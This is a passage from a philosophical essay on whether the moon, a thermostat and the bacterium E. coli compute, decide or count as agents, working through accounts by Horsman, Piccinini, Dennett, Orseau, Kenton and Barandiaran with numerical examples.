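Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, explain computing by comparing it with physics. A physicist making a prediction describes an object in numbers and calculates the next numbers instead of waiting for the object to change. Someone using a computer does the reverse. She sets up an object to represent numbers, lets it change, and translates the result back into numbers instead of calculating it herself. She can rely on the result because people have tested the theory of how the object behaves. The astronomer does both when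 she uses her laptop to calculate numbers and then uses them to predict the moon's position.

Horsman and colleagues argue that a physical system computes only if something encodes information into it and decodes the result. This user need not be human or conscious, and could be another machine. They insist that whether a system has a user is a matter of fact. An observer watching a student with a calculator can test whether the student is entering problems and reading off answers. If a cat walked across a keyboard and happened to type a program for solving an equation, the cat would not be calculating, because cats cannot encode or decode equations.

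The moon's orbit has no such user, so on this account the moon does not compute. More awkwardly, if the astronomer starts the orbit program but dies before reading the answer, and no other person or machine ever reads it, Horsman and colleagues would say that the laptop did not compute, even though every voltage was the same as it would have been otherwise. They compare this case to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which in their view communicated nothing while nobody could read them. Many people would say that the inscriptions had a meaning all along, and that the laptop did compute the moon's position.

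### Telling the time by the moon

On the account of Horsman and colleagues, using the moon as a clock is closer to taking a measurement than to computing, even if a user can make the difference to whether a system is a computer. A traveller who promises to return at the next full moon reads the date from the moon's shape, which is a kind of decoding. But the traveller has not encoded anything, unlike a cook who sets a kitchen timer.

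However, a user could supply the missing step. Suppose she wants to multiply 13 by 3 and knows that the moon moves about 13 degrees a day against the stars. She waits until it passes a certain bright star, which stands for zero, then waits three more days and measures an angle of about 39 degrees between the moon and the star. She has found a starting state to stand for a number, let the moon move, and read the result as a number. This seems to meet the conditions, so the moon is a computer for those three days. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015), which develops the same account, defines a computer as a "usually highly-engineered" device, so its definition doesn't exclude the moon just because nobody engineered it.

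Even so, the moon would be computing multiples of 13, not its own orbit. It would also stop computing if she lost interest, even though the moon itself had not changed.

Piccinini's account is stricter. Using a stone to hold a door open arguably gives the stone a function, and using the moon as a clock might do the same. But the 2007 account requires digits, and the moon moves continuously, passing through every angle between 13 and 26 degrees. The traveller's calendar also has no input, and Piccinini sets aside "computations" without inputs as being of little interest. Later versions allow continuous quantities, so whether the multiplication counts as computation would depend on whether one person's use is enough to create a function.

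### Why a thrown rock does not compute its path

Some recent work tries to say what the moon lacks without relying on users. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, concludes that a thrown rock does not compute its trajectory. The paper's basic condition for computation is that a system's physical states can be sorted into groups, with the current group determining the next one as the abstract rule requires. The groups must also be far enough apart that small disturbances do not move the system from one to another.

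A memory cell meets this condition because its states fall into two groups, high and low voltage, with a gap between them. We can test the moon by dividing its orbit into four quarters and checking its position once a day. If the moon is 10 degrees into the first quarter, it will still be in that quarter the next day, but if it is 85 degrees in, it will have crossed into the second. So knowing only that the moon is in the first quarter does not tell us which quarter it will be in a day later. Narrower sectors have the same problem at their edges.

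If we check the moon only every quarter of a month, it moves from one quarter of its orbit to the next and works as a rough clock with four states. But the quarters have no gaps between them, and nothing pushes the moon back towards the middle of a quarter the way a circuit pushes a stray voltage back towards its proper level.

*The Physical Signature of Computation*, a 2024 book by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini reviewed by Kersten (2026), proposes a related condition. A physical state must carry the same amount of information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it stands for. The laptop's cells meet this condition, because knowing that a cell is at 4.9 volts rather than 5.1 doesn't help us predict the next number. The moon doesn't meet it when we sort its positions into quarters and check daily, because we can use its exact position to predict when it will leave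 the quarter. Anderson and Piccinini also require that an agent be able to use the system, but only for their strongest grade of computing.

Dehghani contrasts the rock with a billiard-ball computer, whose designers constrain the balls' paths so that their collisions carry out logical operations. A ball rolling freely is not a logic gate, but the same ball, obeying the same laws of motion, can be part of one. The computation analogy depends on this difference in arrangement.

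The paper's main proposal is a stricter test, called closure, for whether a system computes on its own. The test grew out of experiments with a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that last for a while and push the droplet, so its past path affects its future one. When experimenters shifted the timing of the bounces, the droplet retraced its path and erased the waves it had left. The system could store, read and erase information, but the experimenters decided when to erase it.

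To pass the closure test, a system must have an internal state that selects its next operation. In the orbit program, a counter can do this by stopping the calculation when it reaches 3. The moon's position affects the pull on it, and the pull affects its next position, but this feedback does not switch the moon from one operation to another. Closure tests independence, not power, and Dehghani accepts that a device that only alternates between two operations forever would pass.

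Purposes still play some part in this argument. Dehghani says that the rock lacks states that support "the intended abstract process", which raises the question of who intends it. The sorting condition does not depend on anyone's intentions, though it seems to let the moon count as a crude clock.

### If everything computes

Campbell and Yang accept that the solar system computes the laws of motion. If God moved the planets to new positions, they would continue from there as the laws require, and Campbell and Yang think counterfactuals of this kind are enough for the system to count as computing those laws. They grant that this conflicts with the everyday use of "compute", but they are interested in the sense that a theory of mind needs.

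The philosopher Jack Copeland challenged anyone who holds this view to describe the solar system's architecture and its algorithm. Campbell and Yang respond with a ring of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, plus one fixed marker. They divide space with imaginary rulers, so that a planet's position becomes a row of 0s and 1s, and they give the ring rules that turn each row into the row for the next moment. With enough rulers, they say, the solar system matches the ring step by step. But as with the quarters of the moon's orbit, two positions with the same row can lead to different rows a moment later. Finer rulers reduce this problem without removing it.

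Digital physics is the stronger view that the universe is a computer. Konrad Zuse, a computer pioneer, and the physicist Edward Fredkin proposed that it is a vast grid of cells, each of which changes according to the states of its neighbours. Seth Lloyd proposed that it is a quantum computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no direct evidence for the grid. The grid proposal requires space and time to be discrete at some level, and it is difficult to reproduce quantum mechanics with it. The encyclopedia also suggests that the quantum version may just restate existing physics in the language of information.

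If everything computes, the analogy has to be about which computation each system performs. This was already the case once the rock counted as running a trivial program. The same laws govern the laptop and the moon, but only the laptop runs the orbit program.

This restatement needs a way to tell which computation a system performs, and that is easier for the laptop than for the moon. The astronomer could have written the program with steps of an hour instead of a day, and the moon's motion would fit either version. The laptop runs only one, and an engineer can find out which by inspecting its memory. The Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?* describes an attempt by David Wolpert and Jan Korbel to define precisely which computation any changing system performs, by mapping the system explicitly onto an abstract machine.

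Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini object to digital physics because it erases the distinction between a simulator and the thing it simulates. The orbit example shows why the distinction is worth keeping, since the faulty memory cell changed the laptop's answer but not the moon's orbit.

The restated analogy is harder to attack but less useful. The original argument could start from a claim almost everyone accepts, that laptops compute and moons do not. If both compute, but compute different things, a defender has to say which computations amount to deciding.

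### If computing depends on an observer

Searle holds that a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it that way. In a 1992 passage that Shagrir quotes, he says that computation is "assigned relative to observers". If he is right, the laptop is a computer only because people treat it as one, and the moon would be a computer too if people treated it the same way.

Labels alone cannot make the laptop and the moon alike, though. Suppose the astronomer enters half the moon's real speed. The laptop will predict a long, narrow orbit that the real moon never follows. We could relabel the moon's positions to match that orbit, but we would have to calculate the orbit ourselves to choose the labels, as with Aaronson's waterfall.

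Shagrir takes a position between these. He agrees that scientists decide to describe the brain as a computer rather than discover that it is one. But he thinks this still leaves something to discover, because what the brain represents may not depend on an observer, even if what a desktop computer represents does.

That possibility raises a different problem for the computation analogy. If a diner's thought about fish is about fish regardless of what anyone else thinks, but a laptop's states are about the moon only because people use them that way, then deciding differs from computing in an important way. The analogy could then be right about the laptop and the moon but misleading about the diner.

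### Purposes, users and the first claim

The analogy's first claim was that computing is a real feature of some systems and not of others. Most accounts that support this claim assume purposes or users. Piccinini's 2007 account requires functions, and the account of Horsman and colleagues requires a user, who could in principle make the moon compute. For Shagrir, whether a system computes depends partly on what people want to explain. Fodor's condition requires none of these, but it excludes too many ordinary computers. The best support without purposes or users comes from the conditions on physical states proposed by Dehghani and by Anderson and Piccinini, which are strict enough to rule out the moon computing its orbit.

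This narrower result is enough for the computation analogy. If every user disappeared while the program was running, the laptop would still have separate, stable states for position, pull and movement, which the moon lacks.

The answer 117 might no longer be wrong. The laptop produced it by the same physical laws that would have produced 245, and it counts as a mistake because the astronomer wanted to know where the moon would be. People also call decisions mistaken, usually judging them by what the person deciding wanted, but the laptop does not want to find the moon.

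## A thermostat that keeps a room warm

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature even though the weather changes and people open and close the windows. It does this by feedback control, in which a device measures the result of its own action and the measurement determines what it does next. Suppose we set a thermostat to 20°C and it repeats these steps every ten minutes:

1. A sensor measures the temperature of the room.
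2. The thermostat compares the reading with the set point, which is 20 degrees.
3. At 19 degrees or below, a switch turns the heating on. At 21 or above, it turns the heating off. At 20 the switch stays as it is, so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping.
4. The room warms up or cools down, and the sensor measures it again.

If the room warms by a degree every ten minutes with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off, an evening looks like this.

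| Time | Room | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 21 | turns off |
| 18:10 | 20 | stays off |
| 18:20 | 19 | turns on |
| 18:30 | 20 | stays on |
| 18:40 | 21 | turns off |

If someone opens a window and the room drops to 16 degrees, the heating stays on for longer to warm it back up. But if a passing star moved the moon into a new orbit, nothing would bring it back to the old one.

A system can return to the same state without feedback control, as a marble does when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. We have to tilt or reshape the bowl to make the marble settle somewhere else, whereas we can make the room settle at 23 degrees by turning a dial that produces no heat itself. The thermostat has separate parts for the target and the measurement, and a small movement of its switch controls the much larger energy of the boiler.

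The thermostat's rules make it a finite-state automaton with two states, on and off. Unlike Putnam's rock, it really implements its automaton, because the heating would have stayed off if the room had been warmer at 18:20. It also has a little memory, since at 20 degrees the heating can be on or off depending on what happened earlier. Whether it computes is less clear. A digital thermostat has a chip that compares two numbers. An older one follows the same rules without numbers, using a metal strip that bends as it warms and opens a switch. Piccinini's later account requires medium-independent states, and the strip is a doubtful case because it has to respond to heat.

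### Because the room was cold

"The thermostat turned the heating on because the room was cold" is true if it only states a cause, like "the pipe burst because the water froze". When we say the same of a person, we give her reason for acting. She noticed the cold, wanted to be warmer and expected the heating to help. The thermostat selects one of two actions, which is nearly all that Lloyd's definition of a decider requires. But unlike Yudkowsky's planner, it has no states that represent what each action would lead to, a warm room or a cold one.

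The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can sensibly describe some machines in terms of reasons. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduces his idea of a system whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett says we take the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour in this way, assuming that it acts rationally. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* contrasts this with two other stances. We take the physical stance when we predict the weather from the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that a computer will do what its designers built it to do. Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance even to a thermostat.

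According to Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, this means that at noon the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. According to a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett holds that we should decide whether something is an intentional system "pragmatically", without asking whether it really has beliefs.

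Taking the intentional stance towards a thermostat adds little, because anyone who knows how the device works can already predict that the heating will come on at 19 degrees. Bennett thinks that talk of goals is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. An animal may look for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and these movements may share no physiological feature that distinguishes them from its other movements. Saying that the animal is looking for food then adds information that a physiological description lacks. By this standard, the thermostat's "desire" for warmth is redundant, since the same mechanism closes the switch every time.

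### Being something and being interpretable as it

Harnad (1990) makes a more basic objection in *Against Computational Hermeneutics*. People may be able to interpret a system as thinking or feeling even if it does neither. Harnad says we cannot simply declare that a thermostat turns on the furnace because it feels cold. A Christian can interpret a communion wafer as the body of Christ, and an astrologer can interpret a pattern of stars as good fortune, but in each case the interpretation comes from the person, not from the wafer or the stars.

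Harnad allows that "thinking" and "feeling" might turn out to name something broader than human experience. To show this, scientists would have to find objective features that accompany our thoughts and feelings and support useful laws, and keeping the old words for those features would have to be helpful. Harnad objects that people apply the words to machines before anyone has made such a discovery. He also grants that interpreting a computer's symbols is less arbitrary than astrology, because the interpretation has to fit the whole system of symbols consistently. But the computer follows its rules in the same way whether or not anyone interprets its symbols. A person's thoughts cannot get their meaning from an interpreter, since the interpreter's own thoughts would need a meaning too.

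Harnad was replying to Eric Dietrich, who believed that thinking is computing. Dietrich's conclusion was the opposite of the computation analogy's: "Humans do not choose, they merely compute." Harnad answered that someone could agree that humans do not choose without agreeing that they only compute. So even if people compute, it does not follow from that alone that they decide.

Harnad argues that some processes are not computation, since a computer simulating a furnace heats nothing. Control is different from heat, because a computer connected to a temperature sensor and a real boiler is an actual thermostat rather than a simulated one. Harnad's objection is therefore strong against the claim that a thermostat feels cold, but weaker against the claim that it controls the temperature. How strong it is against the claim that a thermostat decides depends on whether deciding is more like feeling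 or more like controlling.

Dennett had already answered objections of this type in *True Believers* (1981), which contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, more like whether she has talent or style. Dennett combines the two views, holding that beliefs are objective but that we can detect them only by taking the intentional stance.

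Beliefs and desires are objective because they belong to patterns that survive physical disturbance. In a passage quoted by Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that patterns in human affairs absorb "physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". If a woman promises to be home for dinner, we can predict that she will arrive without knowing whether she will take the bus or walk. Someone who knew only the physics of her body would have to follow every step, and would find our correct prediction miraculous.

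The thermostat has a small pattern of this sort. We can predict that the room will be between 19 and 21 degrees at nine o'clock without knowing how many people will come in or how cold the night will be. Unlike in astrology, the prediction's accuracy doesn't depend on anyone making it. But the pattern that counts as real under Dennett's reply is that the device keeps the room near 20 degrees, and we can state this without mentioning beliefs or desires.

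### Scoring a device against an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a system either as a "device", which follows a rule that gives an output for each input, or as an "agent", which has a goal and mostly takes the actions that best achieve it. They start by treating the two descriptions as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities in light of the system's observed behaviour. If that behaviour has probability D under the device description and G under the agent description, the probability that the system is an agent is G / (G + D).

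Suppose a simplified thermostat has a sensor that reads only "cold" or "warm". Four rules are then possible: always on, always off, on when cold, and on when warm. We also consider four goals: making the room as hot as possible, making it as cold as possible, keeping it near 20 degrees, and keeping it away from 20 degrees. We give each rule a probability of 1/4 among devices and each goal a probability of 1/4 among agents. If the thermostat turns on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, exactly one rule and one goal fit its behaviour, so D and G are both 1/4 and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1/2.

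Suppose a more elaborate controller has to turn the heating on or off in ten different situations, depending on the weather, the time of day and the price of fuel. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. If one of four goals, such as comfort at the lowest cost, correctly predicts all ten choices and the other three do not, G is 1/4 and D is 1/1,024. Because the goal describes the choices more briefly than a list of rules does, the probability that the controller is an agent is high, at 256/257, or about 99.6%.

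Orseau and colleagues also place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because it is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent with a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. If we say that it "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do that.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules depended only on the square in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. The possible goals were the four balloons. Each score below is the negative logarithm of the probability that a description gave to the triangle's path, so a lower score means a better prediction.

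| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 100% |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 100% |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

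The triangle that took 66 steps still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and the device rules predicted its path even less well. For the triangle that changed goals, the result depended on whether the agent description allowed such a change. When it didn't, the triangle's score was 92.1 and the device description did better.

These results depend on which rules and goals we list. For example, "stay close to the walls" was not among the goals, and adding it might have changed the result for the triangle that followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. They also point out that if we allow every possible computer program as a device, one will contain a planner that pursues goals. The device description can then imitate any agent by including the planner, which adds a fixed amount to its length.

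### Replacing the heater with a cooler

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults with this method. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing its goal cannot be much shorter than describing what it does, which is why the simplified thermostat came out at 1/2. The method is also based only on what the system actually did, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent because it is perfect for stopping the water.

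They instead ask whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world in a different way. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3, so it should go right.

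Suppose we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. If the mouse tries to go right, its probability of success is now 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it does better by trying to go left. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about the new ice will switch. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the mouse is an agent, because what it does depends on what its actions lead to. The rock in the pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

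The test for the thermostat is to imagine replacing the heater with a machine that cools the room. At 19 degrees the thermostat turns the machine on, and the room cools to 18. The room is still too cold, so the thermostat leaves the machine on, and the temperature falls to 17, then 16, and so on. The thermostat never reverses its switch, so by this test it is not an agent.

This failure differs from the rock's failure to run a program, though the two are easy to confuse. The thermostat passes Chalmers's test, because it would have behaved differently if the room had been warmer. But its action depends on the state of the room and not on the effect the action will have.

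However, the people who designed the thermostat knew that the heater would warm the room. If they had known that it would cool the room instead, they would probably have wired the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat most programs trained by trial and error in the same way. The training process would produce a different program if actions had different effects, but the finished program usually doesn't adapt. This also matters for language-model agents.

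A different thermostat could pass on its own. Suppose it occasionally tries both positions of the switch, records which one brings the room closer to 20 degrees, and then uses that one. If we replace the heater with a cooler, it will reverse its switch after a few trials. It could look exactly like the ordinary thermostat for years, as long as nobody replaces the heater.

### Reading beliefs into a switch

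We can also ask whether the system's internal physical states could count as beliefs. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that any system that succeeds at regulating something can be interpreted as having a model of it. Their example goal is keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees.

The thermostat from the start of this section meets that goal. On the evening in the table, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the switch is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. So we can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

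These beliefs have to change in a reasonable way when new information comes in. If the thermostat is on and "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, then ten minutes later the room should be at 20 or 21. A reading of 21 turns the switch off, which means "20 or 21", and a reading of 20 leaves it on, which means "19 or 20", so the new belief includes the correct temperature either way. The belief is less exact than the sensor reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information. Both beliefs also imply that the room is between 19 and 25 degrees, so the thermostat always "believes" that it is meeting its goal.

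Nothing in the switch shows that this is the right interpretation. An observer who wanted to allow for open windows would choose a wider range of temperatures for "on". Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use probabilities instead of lists of possible temperatures. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions to earn rewards without being able to see the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo call a system an agent, under a given interpretation, if the beliefs that we assign to its physical states change according to Bayes' rule and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal.

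One of Biehl and Virgo's examples works rather like a thermostat. A machine stores a number between 0 and 1 and updates it by a fixed formula after each input. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Biehl and Virgo interpret the number as the probability that a hidden part of the world is in one of two states. Under this interpretation, the formula is Bayes' rule for a problem that Sondik solved in 1978, and switching outputs at 0.1188 is the best strategy. The interpretation has to be consistent, but the beliefs it attributes to the machine can be false, because the real world need not contain the problem's hidden states or rewards.

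### Whether Putnam's problem returns

Interpreting physical states as beliefs is stricter than Putnam's mapping for the rock, because the interpretation has to work for every input, while Putnam's mapping has to work for only one run. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) show that every machine has a trivial interpretation, but a machine with finitely many states can have a more interesting one only if some changes of state never happen. The thermostat meets this requirement, since a reading of 21 never turns it on.

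Even so, much of the problem returns, because the 2025 theorem applies to a doorstop. The doorstop has only one state, so we interpret it as believing forever that everything is as it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but doubt that we should take the interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose beliefs depend in detail on what she finds.

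McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that if a system always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs, we can invent a world and a goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal strategy. They do this by attributing to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal. A rock on the ground can then count as believing that it must lie still to achieve its goal. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to methods that identify agents by their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues.

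The challenge does not defeat that method. To state the rock's supposed belief, we first have to describe everything the rock does, so attributing the belief doesn't shorten the description. If Orseau and colleagues give complicated goals a low probability, the invented goal will have no advantage over the device description. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are better, and they suspect that limits on memory and thought will be part of the answer.

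### Agency from different points of view

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that we cannot avoid making such choices. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They say that applying each condition requires a commitment that the system itself does not determine. Together these commitments form a "reference frame".

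We have to decide whether the boiler is part of the thermostat or part of its surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that as its goal, unless we have a principle that excludes such goals. Whether a thermostat adapts depends on what we count as a change. Its output changes with the temperature, but the rule connecting the two stays the same.

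Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they call the choice of frame "arbitrary". That seems too strong. We can choose whether to measure a passenger's speed relative to the train or the ground, but we don't choose the result. Likewise, the ordinary thermostat will not reverse its switch when we install a cooler, whatever we think about agency. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain, which is Dennett's criterion.

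Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They propose to look at how a system processes its inputs, and divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react only to the present input.
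- Class II systems also have a memory, but process information by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III is not enough.

They simulated a device from each class. The Class I device was a switch that they describe as a thermostat. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received. The Class III device was a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity based on its recent activity. They sent each device a signal that flipped repeatedly between positive and negative, and measured how far the output lagged behind. The switch had no lag, the ordinary memristor had a small, constant lag, and the adaptive memristor's lag grew steadily. They also sent each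 device a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second. The adaptive memristor amplified the wave more strongly at higher frequencies, while the switch and the ordinary memristor settled at a constant level.

We can learn little about thermostats from the simulation, because it had no feedback loop. An outside timer turned the switch on and off, and the input had no effect on it. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though "bang-bang" is the engineering term for on/off control. The thermostat in the table belongs in Class II, since at 20 degrees its output depends on its past. It would not meet their condition for agency in either class.

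The hierarchy also depends on a choice of the kind that Abel and colleagues describe, because the line between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as part of a device's rule. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to equations that never change. If we count the sensitivity as part of the rule, the rule changes and the device is in Class III. If we count it as another part of the device's memory, the rule is fixed and the device is in Class II.

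### A boundary or a scale

The method of Orseau and colleagues places systems on a scale, from the stone through the thermostat to controllers with many rules and a simple goal. Interpretations in terms of belief also differ by degree, because both the doorstop and the detective have one, but the detective's explains more. Only Kenton and colleagues find a fairly sharp boundary, between the ordinary thermostat and one that tests its own switch. The ordinary thermostat moves to the other side of that boundary if we include its designer in the system we test. But testing it with and without the designer answers two different questions, and each answer is a fact about what would happen.

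The thermostat still differs from the rock and the moon because it has feedback control, whether or not we call it an agent. But feedback control may not be enough for a decision. An ordinary thermostat has a fixed connection between a cold room and a closed switch, and it cannot detect that the connection is a bad one. The designer worked out that closing the switch would warm the room before the thermostat existed.

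## A bacterium that swims towards food

A bacterium that cannot find food eventually starves, but a thermostat comes to no harm if the room stays cold. Some philosophers and biologists think that this difference separates agents from rocks, and that computing has little to do with whether something is an agent. On their view, an agent is a system that, like a living thing, needs to keep itself going and acts to meet that need. This view is the main rival to the computation analogy. If it is right, we could know everything that a system computes and still not know whether it is an agent.

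The usual example is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims towards sugars and other useful chemicals, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight filaments called flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", which points it in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about 1 second and an average tumble about 0.1 seconds. The cell swims at 20 to 60 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second.

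The cell is too small to measure a reliable difference in concentration between its two ends before random motion turns it round, as Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*. Instead, it compares the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising. Berg and Brown tracked single cells under a microscope and found that runs towards an attractive chemical were longer than usual. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* reports that runs away from it lasted about as long as runs where there was no gradient.

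Suppose a cell can swim only left or right, at 30 micrometres a second, and there is sugar to the right. Each tumble points it in a random direction, but its runs last 1.5 seconds to the right and 1 second to the left. On average, it swims 30 micrometres to the left for every 45 to the right, so it gains 15. The two runs and two tumbles take 2.7 seconds, so its average speed towards the sugar is about 5.6 micrometres a second, and it gets a millimetre closer to the sugar in about three minutes.

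The comparison depends on a chemical memory, which *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes:

1. Sugar binds to receptors on the cell's surface. This reduces the amount of a protein inside the cell that triggers tumbles, so the run continues.
2. Over the next few seconds, an enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags cancel the effect of the sugar, and tumbling returns to its normal rate.
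3. If the concentration falls, the receptors have too many tags for the amount of sugar. The cell becomes more likely to tumble until another enzyme removes some of them.

The number of tags therefore reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. The bacterium compares the current concentration with that earlier level, rather than with a fixed set point as a thermostat does. This lets it swim towards more sugar whether the water already contains a lot or hardly any.

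Like Turing's wheel, the cell has states that depend on its input, since it would probably have tumbled sooner if the concentration had not been rising. It is less clear whether the cell computes in Piccinini's sense, because a concentration varies smoothly and is not a string of digits. The cell meets Lloyd's broad definition of a decider, as the thermostat did.

Biologists also use the word "decision" here. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues write in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) that the cells make "behavioral decisions" with much less than one bit of information about whether they are swimming the right way. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A tip that is right 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits.

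In experiments on single cells, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, 2024) found that the signalling pathway captures about a hundredth of the information that arriving molecules could provide. The physics of molecules hitting the cell therefore does not explain why the cell has so little information. Endres reports that in simulations, an ideal cell that used all the available information climbed the gradient only a few times faster.

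### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give the best-known version of the view that agents must maintain themselves. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system itself creates the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and does more than undergo what happens to it.
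- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by goals or norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

They illustrate the conditions with cases that meet only two of them. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and warmth is good for it, but the mother does the warming. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but serve no norm.

A system can meet the condition about activity without supplying most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and makes only small adjustments to its wings. Someone who dives off a cliff falls the same way as someone who slips, but the diver used her muscles to change her relation to the ground when she jumped.

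Barandiaran and colleagues derive individuality and norms from self-maintenance. A cell is a network of chemical processes that keep one another going, and each would run down outside the network. The network builds the membrane that encloses it, and it can continue only in some surroundings. Food is therefore good for the cell whether or not anyone is observing it. They note that planets, by contrast, cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature.

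We can apply the conditions to three of the systems in the computation analogy.

| | Makes its own boundary | Source of activity | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No; it holds together but does not rebuild itself | No | No; nothing counts as failure |
| Thermostat | No; a factory made it | Partly; it switches the heating | No; a person chose 20 degrees |
| *E. coli* | Yes; it builds its membrane | Yes; it changes how it swims | Yes; without food it dies |

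This account can explain why a bacterium that swims away from food is going wrong by a standard that comes from the bacterium itself. In the account of computing, the standard came from the astronomer, and the laptop's wrong answer was a mistake because she wanted to find the moon.

Abel and colleagues argue that all such conditions depend on an observer's choices, including where to draw the system's boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues can use their account to reply that the boundary lies where mutual dependence ends. But fig trees depend on fig wasps for pollination, and the wasps depend on the figs to raise their young, and few people would call a tree and its wasps one individual. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether parts of the surroundings that depend on an agent should count as parts of it.

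### Food that the cell ignores

In their table of examples, Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent if its chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, the chemistry by which it uses food. *E. coli* may meet this condition only in part. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews the evidence. In the 1960s, Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use and ignores others that it uses extensively. Some mutants could still use a chemical but no longer swam towards it. On this evidence, the swimming depends on what the receptors detect, whether or not it benefits the cell.

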